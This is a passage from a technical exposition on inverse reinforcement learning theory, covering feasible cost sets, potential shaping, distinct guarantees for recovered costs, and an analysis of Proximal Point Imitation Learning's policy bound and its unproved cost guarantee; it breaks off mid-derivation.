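# Proving that a cost function recovered by inverse reinforcement learning leads to near-optimal behaviour

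## What a guarantee on a recovered cost has to say

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looks for an objective that would explain an agent's observed behaviour, usually demonstrations by an expert. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead starts from a numerical objective, either a cost to minimise or a reward to maximise, and computes behaviour that does well on it. Arora and Doshi (2018), who survey the field, describe IRL as modelling another agent's preferences to avoid specifying a reward function by hand. Much of the theory goes back to *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000), which characterised the set of all rewards under which an observed policy is optimal.

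An inverse reinforcement learning algorithm outputs a cost function, which people often want to optimise. In general, the resulting behaviour need not do well under the expert's real, unseen objective, even though the algorithm chose the cost to fit the expert. Three quite different guarantees can seem to answer the question of whether it will.

### Markov decision processes and occupancy measures

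The usual setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of choice over time. *Proximal Point Imitation Learning* (Viano, Kamoutsi and colleagues, 2022) writes it as a tuple $(\mathcal S,\mathcal A,P,\nu_0,c,\gamma)$, where $\mathcal S$ is a finite set of states and $\mathcal A$ is a finite set of actions. The process starts in a state drawn from the distribution $\nu_0$. When the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, it incurs a cost $c(s,a)$ between 0 and 1 and moves to state $s'$ with probability $P(s'|s,a)$. A cost incurred at step $t$ has weight $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is strictly between 0 and 1. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state.

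What a policy does over its whole run fits into one vector, the occupancy measure:

$$\mu_\pi(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\Pr\nolimits_\pi[s_t=s,\,a_t=a].$$

This is the discounted frequency with which the policy visits each state-action pair. The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the entries sum to one. With the same normalisation, the expected discounted cost of the policy is

$$\rho_c(\pi)=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^\infty\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big]=\sum_{s,a}\mu_\pi(s,a)\,c(s,a)=\langle\mu_\pi,c\rangle .$$

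So performance is linear in the cost, and the dynamics matter only through the question of which vectors $\mu$ some policy can produce. Those vectors are exactly the nonnegative solutions of the flow equations

$$\sum_a\mu(s',a)=(1-\gamma)\nu_0(s')+\gamma\sum_{s,a}P(s'|s,a)\,\mu(s,a)\quad\text{for every }s',$$

which balance the weight on each state against the weight flowing into it. They cut out a polytope, and finding an optimal policy amounts to minimising a linear function over it. Linearity also gives an inequality that many later arguments lean on: since costs lie in $[0,1]$, two policies can differ in performance by at most $\|\mu_\pi-\mu_{\pi'}\|_1$, whatever the cost is.

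One more piece of notation saves a lot of words. Write

$$\Delta_c(\pi)=\rho_c(\pi)-\min_{\pi'}\rho_c(\pi')$$

for the suboptimality of $\pi$ under $c$. It lies between 0 and 1, and a policy is ε-optimal for $c$ if $\Delta_c(\pi)\le\varepsilon$. When $c$ is the true cost, $\Delta_c(\pi)$ is the regret of $\pi$. A reward is a cost with the sign reversed, so each inequality has a mirror image, and most of the literature uses the mirror image. Several papers also count a fixed number $H$ of steps without discounting. The ideas carry over, though gaps then grow with $H$.

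### Why anyone wants the cost

Reproducing an expert's behaviour in the same environment doesn't require a cost function, because copying the policy is enough. But a policy mixes what the expert wants with what the environment makes easy. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Krause and Ramponi, 2022) gives the example of a human recommending one of several paths to an agent, each leading to a different object. The human may prefer the treasure to the carrot but still recommend the path to the carrot, because the treasure is very hard to reach. If the treasure later becomes easy to reach, the copied policy will still lead the agent to the carrot, whereas a cost that captured the human's preference would lead it to the treasure.

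People recover a cost to reuse it under changed conditions, but also to inspect it. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an explicit reward helps people understand the expert's choices, and that humans are often uncomfortable describing their intent but happy to demonstrate it. Ng and Russell also considered natural systems, such as animals, where the aim is only to learn what objective they are optimising. These uses do not all need the same guarantee. Someone inspecting a cost may care about its values, whereas someone giving it to a planner cares only about the policies the planner produces.

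### The costs that explain an expert

Suppose, for now, that the expert's policy $\pi_E$ is known exactly and is optimal for the true cost. The feasible set is the set of all costs that fit this description:

$$\mathcal C(\pi_E)=\{c:\ \rho_c(\pi_E)\le\rho_c(\pi)\ \text{for every policy }\pi\}.$$

Ng and Russell turned membership into a finite list of linear inequalities. In their basic version the cost depends on the state alone, so $c$ is a vector with one entry per state. Relabel the actions so that the expert takes $a_1$ everywhere, let $P_a$ be the matrix of transition probabilities under action $a$, and let $P_a(i)$ be its row for state $i$. Always playing $a_1$ leads to a vector of long-run costs $V$ that satisfies $V=c+\gamma P_{a_1}V$, hence $V=(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}c$. Now let the agent deviate once, playing $a$ in state $i$ and going back to $a_1$ afterwards. The only thing that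 changes is the expected cost from the next state on, which moves from $P_{a_1}(i)V$ to $P_a(i)V$. By Bellman's optimality principle a policy is optimal from every state exactly when no such single deviation helps, which gives

$$\big(P_{a_1}(i)-P_a(i)\big)(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}c\ \le\ 0\qquad\text{for every state }i\text{ and every action }a\neq a_1 .$$

A two-state example shows how weakly this condition can constrain the cost. Let $a_1$ always lead to state $G$ and $a_2$ always lead to state $B$. Evaluating the matrix inverse reduces the whole condition to $c(G)\le c(B)$, so even knowing the expert's complete policy without error gives only one inequality between two numbers.

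The condition requires optimality from every state, while $\rho_c$ covers only states that the expert reaches. The two agree if the expert visits every state with positive probability. Otherwise the set defined through $\rho_c$ can be larger, because it places no other restriction on a cost in regions the expert never enters, as long as going there does not give a lower total cost than following the expert.

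The zero cost always satisfies the inequalities. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call it a degenerate solution because it makes every policy optimal and is therefore useless in practice. Excluding the zero cost does not solve the problem. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) describes the feasible set as the normal cone to the polytope of occupancy measures at the expert's point, and fixes the scale by requiring the rewards to be nonnegative and sum to one. This requirement excludes the zero reward but still allows a reward that is the same positive constant everywhere, which also makes every policy optimal.

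There is a second source of ambiguity that has nothing to do with degenerate costs. Take any function $\Phi$ of the state, called a potential, and add to each transition from $s$ to $s'$ the amount

$$F(s,a,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

This is potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) introduced in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations*. Along any trajectory the discounted sum of these additions telescopes, because each $\gamma^{t+1}\Phi(s_{t+1})$ cancels against the next term, leaving only $-\Phi(s_0)$. The start state does not depend on the policy, so every policy's performance shifts by the same constant, $-(1-\gamma)\sum_s\nu_0(s)\Phi(s)$. Therefore $\Delta_c(\pi)$ is unchanged for every policy, and optimal policies stay optimal. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that apart from positive linear rescaling, any other transformation of the reward may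 produce suboptimal policies unless one assumes more about the MDP. To write the shaped cost as a function of state and action alone, one averages $\Phi(s')$ over the next state. The shaped cost then depends on $P$, and this will matter once the dynamics change.

It would be a mistake to conclude that the feasible set is just the true cost and its shaped versions. The converse concerns transformations that are safe in all MDPs, and here there is one MDP and one expert. Metelli and coauthors found an explicit description of the feasible set in 2021, and Lindner and colleagues extended it to problems with a fixed horizon. For discounted costs it reads

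$$c(s,a)=A(s,a)\,\mathbf 1\{\pi_E(a|s)=0\}+V(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,V(s'),\qquad A\ge 0,$$

with $V$ an arbitrary function of the state. The last two terms are potential shaping applied to the zero cost, with $\Phi=-V$. The first is a nonnegative penalty on actions that the expert never takes. So, up to shaping, a feasible cost is nothing but a choice of penalties. The demonstrations determine where penalties may go and leave their size completely open, zero included.

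### Three claims that sound alike

Write $c_{\text{true}}$ for the true cost, $\hat c$ for the recovered cost and $\hat\pi$ for the policy that the algorithm returns, if it returns one. The first claim is about the policy:

$$\text{(a)}\qquad \Delta_{c_{\text{true}}}(\hat\pi)\le\varepsilon .$$

Papers often prove (a) relative to the expert, by bounding $\rho_{c_{\text{true}}}(\hat\pi)-\rho_{c_{\text{true}}}(\pi_E)$. Adding the expert's regret, which is zero if the expert is optimal, then gives (a). Since (a) does not involve $\hat c$, one can prove it without a sensible $\hat c$. If the occupancy measure of $\hat\pi$ is close to the expert's, the inequality with $\|\mu_\pi-\mu_{\pi'}\|_1$ completes the proof for every cost at once. Abbeel and Ng (2004) write in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that their policy comes close to the expert's performance under the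 unknown reward "even though we may never recover the expert's reward function".

The second claim puts the expert under the recovered cost:

$$\text{(b)}\qquad \Delta_{\hat c}(\pi_E)\le\varepsilon .$$

Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, call the left-hand side the non-compatibility of $\hat c$ with the expert. It is zero exactly on the feasible set, and its value ranks the costs outside the set. They illustrate it with a single choice between a muffin, a cake and a vegetable soup. Translated into costs between 0 and 1, the expert's true costs are 0 for the muffin, 0.005 for the cake and 1 for the soup, so the expert eats the muffin. A candidate that swaps the first two numbers has non-compatibility 0.005. A candidate with cost 1 for the muffin and the cake and 0 for the soup has non-compatibility 1. Both candidates are outside the feasible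 set, so membership in the set doesn't distinguish them, although the first is obviously the better model of this person's tastes.

The third claim is the one a user of $\hat c$ needs:

$$\text{(c)}\qquad \text{for every policy }\pi:\quad \Delta_{\hat c}(\pi)\le\varepsilon\ \Longrightarrow\ \Delta_{c_{\text{true}}}(\pi)\le f(\varepsilon).$$

Lazzati and colleagues formulate it in nearly these terms when they ask whether a learned reward can be used for ordinary reinforcement learning. Here $f$ is some nondecreasing function. The guarantee is informative only if $f$ is small, because regret never exceeds 1 and so $f(\varepsilon)=1$ holds for any cost. For the candidate that swaps muffin and cake, the worst an ε-optimal policy can do is eat soup with probability ε and cake the rest of the time, so $f(\varepsilon)=0.005+0.995\,\varepsilon$. This is a good guarantee, although better planning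 cannot bring the bound below 0.005. For the candidate that favours soup, $f(0)=1$, so even a policy that is exactly optimal for that candidate can have the maximum regret.

If $\hat\pi$ comes from optimising $\hat c$ to within ε, then (c) implies (a), with $f(\varepsilon)$ in place of ε. Neither (a) nor (b) implies (c). The zero cost satisfies (b) perfectly but has $f(0)=1$ in the muffin problem. Claim (c) also does not imply (b), because a cost can be safe to optimise and still explain the expert's behaviour poorly. Suppose $\hat c$ is 0 for cake and 1 for both muffin and soup. Every near-optimal policy for $\hat c$ then eats mostly cake, which is fine under the true cost, and $f$ is the same as for the swapped candidate. But the expert, who eats the muffin, incurs the highest possible cost under $\hat c$.

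Multiplying $\hat c$ by 0.01 preserves the preferences but shrinks every gap a hundredfold, so with ε = 0.01 every policy becomes ε-optimal. A function $f$ is therefore meaningful only once the scale of $\hat c$ is fixed. Measuring suboptimality as a ratio of performances instead of a difference removes the dependence on scale, but the ratio changes when a constant is added to the reward. Lazzati and colleagues show that a measure unaffected by both scaling and adding a constant can record only which of two performances is larger, which is too little to be useful. In practice one has to normalise, and comparing two theorems requires checking how each paper does it.

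### The choices inside claim (c)

Claim (c) as written still refers to one unknown $c_{\text{true}}$ and one environment. A theorem has to quantify over what the learner does not know. With $\mathcal K$ for the set of true costs that remain possible and $\Delta^{P'}$ for suboptimality under transition law $P'$, the full statement about a single recovered cost is

$$\text{for every }c\in\mathcal K\text{ and every policy }\pi:\quad \Delta^{P'}_{\hat c}(\pi)\le\varepsilon\ \Longrightarrow\ \Delta^{P'}_{c}(\pi)\le f(\varepsilon).$$

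Both occurrences of "every" can weaken to "some", and $P'$ may or may not be the law under which the expert acted.

A guarantee for some near-optimal policy of $\hat c$ is almost useless, because whenever (b) holds and the expert is optimal, the expert's own policy is an example. Even the zero cost satisfies such a guarantee. A planner run on $\hat c$ need not return the expert's policy, and the user needs a bound on whatever it does return. A guarantee for every exactly optimal policy is stronger and appears often in the literature, but it covers only ε = 0. As Lazzati and colleagues remark, computing an exactly optimal policy is close to impossible in practice, so people settle for an ε-optimal one. The full guarantee covers every ε-optimal policy.

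The guarantee can likewise be stated for some consistent true cost or for all of them. If $\hat c$ is feasible, the first version of (c) holds trivially, with $\hat c$ itself as the true cost and $f(\varepsilon)=\varepsilon$. The harder version covers every cost in $\mathcal K$, since the learner cannot tell which one the expert has. An intermediate version changes the order of the quantifiers. Lindner and colleagues define success for an algorithm that estimates the whole feasible set, and their first condition is that, for each possible true reward, the recovered set has some member whose optimal policies all perform well under that true reward. They compare this to recall, and add a second condition, like precision, that each recovered reward must be close in the same sense to some possible true one. These conditions are natural for a set, but they do not tell a user which member to optimise,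 because the suitable member may differ from one possible truth to the next. The displayed statement requires one $\hat c$ that works for all of them.

How demanding it is to require a guarantee for every cost in $\mathcal K$ depends on which costs $\mathcal K$ contains. If the expert is optimal and its policy is known, $\mathcal K$ is the feasible set. If the expert is suboptimal by an amount known to lie between $L$ and $U$, *Reward Compatibility* (2025) defines $\mathcal K$ as the set of rewards under which the expert's suboptimality falls in that range. A positive $L$ rules out the zero cost, under which every policy is optimal. Prior knowledge shrinks $\mathcal K$ further. For example, Viano and colleagues assume that the true cost is a weighted sum of known features, and *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces* (2024) admits only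 Lipschitz costs, which cannot change faster than in proportion to distance. A richer model of how the expert errs can also shrink $\mathcal K$. Finite data have the opposite effect, because a limited number of trajectories leaves the expert's policy uncertain, and guarantees then hold only up to an error and with some probability $1-\delta$.

The remaining choice is the dynamics. If $P'=P$, the user optimises $\hat c$ in the expert's own environment. If $P'\neq P$, the user transfers $\hat c$ to a new environment, and plans and evaluates policies under $P'$. The theorem may then cover one known target environment or a whole class of them. Transfer is the main reason for wanting a cost, but the shaping term, which leaves the optimal policies unchanged under $P$, can change which policies are optimal under $P'$. A milder mismatch, between these two cases, can occur even when nobody intends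 any transfer, as when Lindner and colleagues plan in an estimated environment and evaluate the resulting policy in the real one.

We can classify every later theorem and counterexample by the policies, true costs and dynamics it covers. Viano and colleagues proved (a) for their algorithm and left the near-optimality of the recovered cost to future work. The natural reading of that open problem is (c) for every near-optimal policy and every true cost that their assumptions allow, in the same environment as the demonstrations.

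## Proximal Point Imitation Learning: a proved policy bound and an unproved cost

Abbeel and Ng's argument bounds the performance of a learned policy without identifying the expert's cost. Viano and colleagues based their 2022 algorithm, Proximal Point Imitation Learning, on the same argument. It also computes an explicit cost, but the evidence that this cost is good comes only from experiments.

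### Matching the expert under every cost in a class

Suppose the true cost belongs to a known class $\mathcal C$. For any policy $\pi$, let

$$d_{\mathcal C}(\pi,\pi_E)=\max_{c\in\mathcal C}\big(\rho_c(\pi)-\rho_c(\pi_E)\big).$$

This is the most that the cost of $\pi$ can exceed the expert's under any member of the class. The true cost is a member, so the excess under it is at most $d_{\mathcal C}(\pi,\pi_E)$. Showing that a learner makes this distance small therefore proves claim (a) relative to the expert. It doesn't matter which member is the true cost, or whether the expert is optimal for it.

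Most of this work takes the class to be weighted sums $c_w=\sum_i w_i\phi_i$ of $m$ known features. For driving, Abbeel and Ng suggest features such as whether the car has just hit another car and whether it is in the middle lane. A policy's cost then depends only on its feature expectations, the vector $\rho_\Phi(\pi)$ with entries $\rho_{\phi_i}(\pi)$. If this vector lies within ε of the expert's, then by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the two policies' costs differ by at most ε for every weight vector of length at most one.

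Abbeel and Ng find such a policy iteratively. In each round, they find the unit weight vector under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, compute an optimal policy for the corresponding cost, and add it to the list. They stop once the margin is at most ε. Some mixture of the listed policies, which picks one at random at the start and follows it throughout, then has feature expectations within ε of the expert's. This takes at most on the order of $\frac{m}{(1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{m}{(1-\gamma)\varepsilon}$ rounds.

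In each round, the algorithm guesses a cost in order to expose a difference between the expert and the policies found so far. In the projection variant, the weight vector is the difference between the expert's feature expectations and those of the current mixture. Its length is therefore at most ε when the loop stops, so better imitation leaves the final weights closer to zero.

Syed and Schapire's *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* recasts the search as a zero-sum game. The learner picks a policy, an opponent picks a cost from the class, and the learner's loss is its excess cost over the expert. The weights must be nonnegative and sum to one, which amounts to assuming we know in advance whether each feature is good or bad. With that knowledge the learner can outperform the expert, because a policy that incurs less of every bad feature is better whatever the weights are.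 The number of rounds their algorithm needs grows with $\log m$ instead of $m\log m$.

By the minimax theorem the order of play does not affect the value of the game. For a convex, compact class,

$$\zeta^\star=\min_\pi\max_{c\in\mathcal C}\big(\rho_c(\pi)-\rho_c(\pi_E)\big)=\max_{c\in\mathcal C}\min_\pi\big(\rho_c(\pi)-\rho_c(\pi_E)\big)=-\min_{c\in\mathcal C}\Delta_c(\pi_E).$$

The last expression contains the non-compatibility $\Delta_c(\pi_E)$, the expert's suboptimality under the candidate cost $c$. The learner is therefore guaranteed to beat the expert by a margin equal to the smallest non-compatibility of any cost in the class. If some cost in the class makes the expert optimal, that margin is zero and the learner is guaranteed only to match the expert.

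### One concave problem per iteration

Many earlier algorithms alternate between updating the cost and updating the policy, which Viano and colleagues describe as prone to instability and poor convergence. Proximal Point Imitation Learning instead updates the cost and an estimate of the action values together, by maximising a single concave function.

This requires a structural assumption, the linear MDP. At every state-action pair the $m$ features are nonnegative and sum to one, and there are $m$ probability distributions $\omega_1,\dots,\omega_m$ over states such that

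$$P(s'|s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^m\phi_i(s,a)\,\omega_i(s').$$

The features at $(s,a)$ are the weights for mixing $m$ next-state distributions shared by all state-action pairs. The learner knows the weights but not the distributions. Because costs are linear in the same features, the learner can write the expected discounted cost of taking an action and then following any fixed policy as $Q_\theta(s,a)=\sum_i\theta_i\phi_i(s,a)$. Any finite MDP fits the assumption if each state-action pair gets its own feature, but then $m$ equals the number of pairs.

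The $k$-th iteration seeks a policy that minimises the distance to the expert plus a penalty for moving away from the previous policy $\pi_{k-1}$. This is the proximal-point method from optimisation. The penalty is the sum of a relative entropy between the old and new feature expectations, weighted by $1/\eta$, and a relative entropy between the old and new action probabilities, weighted by $1/\alpha$. The opponent chooses its cost in response to the new policy, whereas in the more common mirror descent it would respond to the old one. The two schemes coincide in ordinary reinforcement learning, where the objective is linear, but not in imitation.

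Exchanging the minimum and the maximum lets one solve for the policy in closed form, which leaves a function of the cost weights $w$ and the value parameters $\theta$ alone:

$$\mathcal G_k(w,\theta)=-\frac1\eta\log\sum_{i}\rho_{\phi_i}(\pi_{k-1})\,e^{-\eta\,\delta_i}+(1-\gamma)\sum_s\nu_0(s)V_\theta(s)-\langle w,\hat\rho_E\rangle,$$

$$V_\theta(s)=-\frac1\alpha\log\sum_a\pi_{k-1}(a|s)\,e^{-\alpha Q_\theta(s,a)},\qquad \delta_i=w_i+\gamma\sum_{s'}\omega_i(s')V_\theta(s')-\theta_i .$$

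Here $\hat\rho_E$ is the average of the expert's discounted features over the demonstrations, $V_\theta$ is a soft minimum of the action values, and $\delta_i$ measures how far Bellman's equation fails for feature $i$. The first term handles those failures. The rest of the function estimates the best achievable cost from the start state minus the expert's cost, so maximising the function favours weights that make the expert look close to optimal.

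The policy update then shifts probability towards actions with low estimated cost:

$$\log\frac{\pi_k(a|s)}{\pi_{k-1}(a|s)}=\alpha\,\big(V_{\theta_k}(s)-Q_{\theta_k}(s,a)\big).$$

The learner does not know the $\omega_i$, so it runs $\pi_{k-1}$ to collect transitions, estimates the missing expectations by ridge regression, and takes $T$ noisy gradient steps on $\mathcal G_k$. After $K$ iterations, the algorithm returns a mixture that picks one of the $K$ policies at random. The cost weights $w_1,\dots,w_K$ are by-products, and the published pseudocode does not list them as output.

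The gradient steps start from $w=0$, $\theta=0$ in every iteration. Suppose the weights range over the unit ball and $\pi_{k-1}$ already has exactly the feature expectations $\hat\rho_E$. Keeping that policy then adds nothing to the objective, so the maximum of $\mathcal G_k$ is 0, and the starting point attains it. Exact gradient ascent would stay there and return the zero cost, since the objective does not favour an informative cost once imitation is perfect. In practice the policies only approach the expert, so the weights need not vanish, but the tendency is the same as in Abbeel and Ng's projection variant.

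### The bound on the learned policy

The analysis also assumes feature excitation, which requires every policy $\pi_k$ that the algorithm produces to explore all directions of the feature space. Formally, the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix $\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim\mu_{\pi_k}}[\phi(s,a)\phi(s,a)^{\top}]$ must be at least $\beta>0$ for every $\pi_k$. With one feature per state-action pair, the matrix is diagonal and its entries are visit frequencies, so $\beta$ can be no larger than the frequency of the rarest pair. A deterministic policy with a choice of actions then violates the condition, because it never visits some pairs. The condition is also hard to check before running the algorithm, because it depends on the policies the algorithm produces.

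Let $e_k$ be the amount by which the gradient steps of iteration $k$ fall short of the maximum of $\mathcal G_k$. Theorem 1 of Viano and colleagues states that, with at least $2\log(2m/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ expert trajectories of length at least $\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\log\frac1\varepsilon$, the returned policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies

$$d_{\mathcal C}(\hat\pi,\pi_E)\le\frac1K\Big(\frac{\log m}{\eta}+\frac{\log|\mathcal A|}{\alpha}+C\sum_{k}\sqrt{e_k}+\sum_k e_k\Big)+\varepsilon$$

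with probability at least $1-\delta$, where

$$C=\frac{1}{\beta\eta}\Big(\sqrt{\tfrac{2\alpha}{1-\gamma}}+\sqrt{8\eta}\Big)+\sqrt{\tfrac{18\alpha}{1-\gamma}}.$$

The proof tracks the relative entropy between the iterates and a fixed ideal occupancy measure. Summed over all iterations, the changes in this entropy telescope and leave only the initial values, which give the two logarithms. When a maximisation is inexact, an error of $e_k$ shifts the occupancy measure by order $\sqrt{e_k}$. This follows from Pinsker's inequality, which bounds the $\ell_1$ distance between two distributions by a constant times the square root of their relative entropy. The division by $\beta$ enters at this step because an error in a rarely visited feature can have a large relative effect. The final ε accounts for estimating the expert's feature expectations from a sample.

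With $m = 100$ features, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.9, the theorem requires 1,659 expert trajectories of 24 steps each. That number bounds the error in each feature by ε, which also keeps the total weighted error within ε when the weights are nonnegative and sum to one. For weights in the Euclidean unit ball, the total can reach $\sqrt m\,\varepsilon$, so keeping it within ε takes about $m$ times as many trajectories.

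Theorem 2 bounds $e_k$ by a quantity of order $\frac{mD}{\beta\sqrt T}$ when η is at most 1, with $D=\frac{1+|\log\beta|}{1-\gamma}$. For $\eta=\alpha=1$, the logarithmic terms shrink to order ε after about $1/\varepsilon$ iterations, but the term with $\sqrt{e_k}$ does so only if $e_k$ is of order $\varepsilon^2$, which takes about $\varepsilon^{-4}$ gradient steps per iteration. Under Corollary 1, the algorithm needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-5}$ transitions from the environment and $\varepsilon^{-2}$ expert trajectories in total, so halving the error multiplies the transitions by 32. An offline variant avoids using the environment by penalising movement away from the expert's feature expectations instead of the previous policy's, and it has a similar guarantee.

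These counts do not depend on the number of states except through $m$ and $\beta$, and the expert can be arbitrarily suboptimal. But the bound applies only to $\hat\pi$. The weights $w_k$ enter it only through the $e_k$, that is, through how well they maximise $\mathcal G_k$.

### Which costs solve the dual program

The closest the paper comes to a theorem about costs is Proposition 4, in an appendix. It describes the dual of the imitation problem, in which the cost is a variable to solve for. The derivation starts from the exchange of minimum and maximum above. With the weights $w$ fixed, the inner problem is ordinary reinforcement learning, and linear-programming duality replaces its minimum over occupancy measures by a maximum over value functions. The result is

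$$\max_{w,V,Q}\ (1-\gamma)\sum_s\nu_0(s)V(s)-\langle\mu_{\pi_E},c_w\rangle$$

subject to $Q(s,a)=c_w(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)V(s')$ and $V(s)\le Q(s,a)$ for every state and action.

For fixed $w$, the best choice of $V$ makes the first term equal to the optimal cost under $c_w$, so the objective becomes $-\Delta_{c_w}(\pi_E)$. Solving the dual therefore means finding the cost with the smallest non-compatibility. According to Proposition 4, when the weights lie in the unit ball, the costs that solve the dual are exactly the members of $\mathcal C$ for which the expert is optimal, which is the feasible set restricted to $\mathcal C$.

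The unit ball contains $w=0$, so the zero cost solves the dual. If the expert is optimal for the true cost, the true weights also solve it, but nothing in the program favours them over the zero weights. If the expert is even slightly suboptimal, the true weights no longer solve the dual, while the zero weights still do. Syed and Schapire's restriction to nonnegative weights that sum to one excludes the zero cost, but in a linear MDP it still allows a cost that is just as uninformative. The features sum to one at every state-action pair, so equal weights produce the constant cost $1/m$.

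Junca and Leiva (2025), in *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization*, reach the same set from inverse optimisation, which asks what objective would make an observed decision optimal. By complementary slackness, a standard optimality condition for linear programs, the expert is optimal for $c$ exactly when some value function $V$ makes

$$c(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)V(s')-V(s)$$

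nonnegative everywhere and zero at every pair the expert visits. This quantity is the penalty on unused actions that appears in the explicit formula for the feasible set.

Junca and Leiva regard the choice among so many costs as ill-posed and add a term that pulls the learned cost towards a prior guess. Without that term, their problem reduces to the apprenticeship problem above. The term selects a cost, but whether that cost is safe to optimise depends on how good the guess was.

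### What a small saddle-point gap guarantees

An algorithm only solves the game approximately, so the useful question is what an approximate solution guarantees for each player. Write $L(\pi,w)=\rho_{c_w}(\pi)-\rho_{c_w}(\pi_E)$ for the learner's payment. The saddle-point gap of a pair $(\hat\pi,\hat w)$ is the total that the two players could still gain by changing their choices one at a time. With $\hat c=c_{\hat w}$, it splits exactly into two familiar quantities:

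$$\max_{w}L(\hat\pi,w)-\min_\pi L(\pi,\hat w)=d_{\mathcal C}(\hat\pi,\pi_E)+\Delta_{\hat c}(\pi_E).$$

Suppose the gap is at most ε. Non-compatibility is never negative, so $d_{\mathcal C}(\hat\pi,\pi_E)\le\varepsilon$, which is claim (a) relative to the expert. If the class contains the zero cost or a constant cost, $d_{\mathcal C}$ is never negative either, so $\Delta_{\hat c}(\pi_E)\le\varepsilon$, which is claim (b). Otherwise, the bound on $\Delta_{\hat c}(\pi_E)$ weakens to $\varepsilon-\zeta^\star$.

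The gap also bounds the learned policy's suboptimality under the recovered cost, because

$$\Delta_{\hat c}(\hat\pi)=L(\hat\pi,\hat w)+\Delta_{\hat c}(\pi_E)\le d_{\mathcal C}(\hat\pi,\pi_E)+\Delta_{\hat c}(\pi_E)\le\varepsilon .$$

So when the class includes the zero cost, the expert's policy and $\hat\pi$ are both near-optimal for $\hat c$ and perform about as well as the expert under the true cost. Claim (c) concerns every other near-optimal policy of $\hat c$, and the gap does not restrict those. For example, the expert's policy paired with the zero cost has a gap of exactly zero, even though every policy is optimal under the zero cost. Running the algorithm for longer or with more demonstrations cannot rule out this pair.

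Viano and colleagues prove a result slightly weaker than a bound on the full gap. The central inequality in their proof compares the algorithm's iterates with a single occupancy measure $\mu^\star$, which minimises the distance to the expert. When the weights range over the unit ball, $\mu^\star$ has the same feature expectations as the expert, so the term that would have measured $\Delta_{\hat c}(\pi_E)$ vanishes, apart from sampling error. As stated, the theorem therefore does not imply claim (b) either.

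This looks repairable, because the proof appears to use only that $\mu^\star$ satisfies the flow equations, which every policy's occupancy measure does. Let $\bar w=\frac1K\sum_k w_k$ be the average of the weights. Replacing $\mu^\star$ with the occupancy measure of a policy that is optimal for $c_{\bar w}$ would bound $\Delta_{c_{\bar w}}(\pi_E)$ by essentially the same expression. But this result would hold for the averaged weights, while the paper's experiments show the cost from the last iteration.

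### Two gridworld tests of the recovered cost

Most of the paper's experiments evaluate the learned policy, on tasks ranging from small tabular problems to the Atari game Pong and MuJoCo simulations of moving bodies. Viano and colleagues say in their acknowledgements that an anonymous reviewer prompted them to examine the recovered cost.

The first test uses a 5×5 gridworld, where an agent moves between cells. The authors plot the true cost and $c_K$, the cost from the last iteration, along with the optimal value function for each. The two value functions show the same pattern, and the authors report that the optimal policy for $c_K$ is nearly optimal for the true cost.

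This is direct evidence about the recovered cost, and it concerns the right quantity, the true cost of a policy optimised for $\hat c$. But it comes from one grid with one true cost, and the reported result is for the optimal policy for $c_K$. In the notation of claim (c), it suggests that $f(0)$ is small in this instance. It does not show how fast $f$ grows when the planner is only approximately optimal, or cover the other true costs that would have produced the same demonstrations.

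The second test uses the recovered cost in a gridworld where the effects of Down and Left are swapped, as are those of Up and Right. The expert's policy from the original grid and the policy that imitates it both perform poorly there, but a policy optimised in the new grid for the recovered cost is optimal for the true cost.

Proximal Point Imitation Learning was expected to do well at this because it already has the cost weights. Methods such as IQ-Learn learn only action values, so they need the transition probabilities or further interaction with the environment to turn those values into a cost.

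Swapping the actions leaves the agent with the same moves in every cell, under different names. If the true and recovered costs both depend only on the cell, each policy in the old grid has a renamed counterpart in the new grid with the same costs, so success in the first grid guarantees success in the second. The test is more demanding if the recovered cost also depends on actions, because it may then contain a shaping term computed from the old transitions, which may not cancel under the new ones. Viano and colleagues say they do not expect transfer to succeed in general, because their method does nothing about shaping.

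"Proximal Point Imitation Learning" lists "rigorous arguments for the near-optimality of the recovered cost function" as future work in its conclusion. Its appendix on future directions discusses faster proximal steps, primal-dual variants and inexact policy updates, but not this problem.

### A follow-up with a better policy bound

*Imitation Learning in Discounted Linear MDP without exploration assumptions* (Viano, Skoulakis and Cevher, 2024) improves the guarantee for the policy. It states that the older algorithm needs about $\frac{m^2}{\beta^6(1-\gamma)^9\varepsilon^5}$ transitions, which grows at least as fast as $m^8$ because $\beta$ can never exceed $1/m$. The paper's new algorithm, ILARL, drops the excitation assumption and needs about $\frac{m^3}{(1-\gamma)^8\varepsilon^4}$. It explores by subtracting a bonus from the estimated cost of actions whose features are rare in its data.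 For problems with a fixed number of steps, a variant that receives each new cost before choosing its policy reduces the dependence on $\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon^{-2}$.

The proof makes the role of the cost explicit. With $\pi_k$ and $w_k$ for the policy and weights in round $k$, the learner's total excess cost over the expert splits into

$$\sum_k\big\langle c_{w_k},\,\mu_{\pi_k}-\mu_{\pi_E}\big\rangle+\sum_k\big\langle w_{\text{true}}-w_k,\ \rho_\Phi(\pi_k)-\rho_\Phi(\pi_E)\big\rangle .$$

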